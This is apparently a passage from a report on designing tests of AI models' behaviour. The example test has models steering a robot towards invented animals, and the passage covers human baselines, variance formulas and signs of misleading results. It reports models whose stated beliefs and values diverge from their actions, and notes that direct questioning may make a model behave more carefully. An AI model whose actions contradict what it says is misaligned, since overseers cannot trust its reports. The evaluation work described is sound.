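People should see the same films as the model, with instructions as close as possible to the model's. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) present a practical way to do this in *CogGym*. They write each experiment in a standard format, which software turns into a web page for people and a prompt for models. They have converted 258 published experiments and given them to 50 models. The best model accounted for 59 per cent of the variation in people's average answers in text experiments, and the best result for video was 43 per cent. In both cases, the answers of one half of the human participants accounted for more than 90 per cent of the variation in the other half's, so inconsistent human answers explain little of the shortfall.

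Each person should see only a few kinds of animal, because people soon stop being beginners. The design therefore collects a little data from each of many people and a lot from the model. *SIMA 2* (2025), a paper on an agent based on Google's Gemini that plays three-dimensional video games, reports that new human players learned a game's mechanics and layout within two or three tasks. Its comparison with the agent's first attempts therefore counted only people's first attempts, which succeeded on roughly 19 per cent of the tasks in one unfamiliar game and 32 per cent in another. The paper cautions against reading too much into this comparison, because people more often ran out of time, whereas the agent explored badly.

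It is also unclear how new the games were to *SIMA 2*, as it was with *Pulp Fiction* and TRIBE. The developers had left Minecraft, one of the games, out of the agent's gameplay training. But Gemini had already learned a lot about the world, presumably including Minecraft, and the developers think this knowledge helped the agent.

Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) argue in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* that tests designed for people can make an AI system look more or less capable than it is, and that researchers who study animals have faced this problem for decades. For instance, a model may fail the test because it can't steer the robot. The tester could check this by asking it to drive up to a rock.

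Finally, the tester should repeat the test on models from several developers, because one model's results can be consistent across reruns and still differ from those of other models. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) illustrates this with simulated ratings. Three imaginary models rated how appropriate various responses were, with four prompts and five runs of each. The typical agreement between runs was 0.93, where 1 is perfect, but disagreement between models about which responses were better accounted for more of the variation in the ratings (9.5 per cent) than differences between runs did (6.7 per cent).

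### How many kinds of animal?

The model may follow the setting more often with some kinds of animal than with others, so the earlier formula for the uncertainty of an average needs a third term. With F families, I items in each family and R runs of each item, it becomes:

Var(mean) = family variance / F + item variance / (F·I) + rerun variance / (F·I·R)

The family variance measures how much the model's average behaviour differs from one kind of animal to another. The item variance now measures only the differences between films about the same kind of animal. Adding families reduces all three terms, adding films per family reduces the last two, and adding reruns reduces only the last.

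Suppose the tester wants to know how often the model follows the setting in conflict cases, and that the family variance is 0.02, the item variance is 0.02 and the rerun variance is 0.16. The first two split the item variance of 0.04 from the earlier example equally. The last column of the table shows how many completely independent answers would give the same precision.

| Families | Films per family | Runs of each film | Calls to the model | Standard error | Equivalent independent answers |
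|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 5 | 600 | 0.046 | 95 |
| 12 | 10 | 50 | 6,000 | 0.043 | 108 |
| 40 | 3 | 5 | 600 | 0.031 | 214 |
| 120 | 1 | 5 | 600 | 0.024 | 333 |

With only 12 families, ten times as many reruns would hardly reduce the standard error. Even infinitely many films and runs would leave it at 0.041, because those 12 families might be unusual. Spreading the same 600 calls over 40 families of three films each would cut the standard error by a third. If the model followed the setting 70 per cent of the time, the margin of error would be about six percentage points instead of nine.

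With one film per family, as the table suggests, the tester could not separate family variance from item variance. New families may also take much more work than new films, because each one needs a new body, walk and call. Three films for each of 40 families is a reasonable compromise, though 40 is slightly below the minimum of about 50 groups that *GYROval* (2026) gives for a standard method of estimating errors from grouped data. With fewer groups, that method tends to understate the error, so the result for 12 families would be doubly unreliable.

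The true family variance may be quite different from 0.02, which corresponds to a typical difference of 14 percentage points from the average. In *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026), a small vision-language model learned new nouns from pictures and then had to make other words agree with them in number. It was right 74.4 per cent of the time when the pictures showed one invented creature, 67.4 per cent with another and 69.5 per cent with pink blobs. These scores vary much less than in the example, though the task was also very different. A pilot with about ten kinds of animal would give a rough estimate of the variance before the tester runs the full test with 40.

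### Signs that a good result is misleading

A model may succeed by using surface cues. In *EgoGapBench* (2026), for example, models watch a video filmed from one person's viewpoint and choose what that person should do. Models chose an added wrong option between 35 and 52 per cent of the time when it described an action visible in the video, and about 10 per cent of the time when it came from an unrelated video. In the animal test, a model might approach because a visitor in the film is walking towards the animal. The tester can check this by keeping the animal and the setting the same and making the visitor walk the other way.

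Another bad sign is that the choice depends on wording. If the model approaches a "creature" but avoids an "animal", or prefers whichever command comes first in the list, its choice is weak evidence of how it treats tollocks. The tester should write several versions of the instructions and use all of them with every film. Different wordings for one film don't count as new items. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) puts a prompt, its paraphrases and all their answers in one group, because they share a topic and difficulty.

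The model's stated choice may also differ from its actions. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a model had to navigate a simple grid. In three examples, it correctly reported that a wall blocked the direction it had chosen, but went that way anyway. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found only a weak match between the values that ten leading models endorsed and the choices they made in particular situations.

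The tester should therefore let some copies of the model steer the robot and ask other copies whether the animal is dangerous. Asking in the same conversation could make the model more careful, as a direct question may have done for Mythos 5. If 80 per cent of the copies that are asked call the animal dangerous, and 60 per cent of those steering the robot approach it, then in at least 40 per cent of runs the model must be leading visitors towards an animal it would have called dangerous if asked, because both groups have seen the same films.
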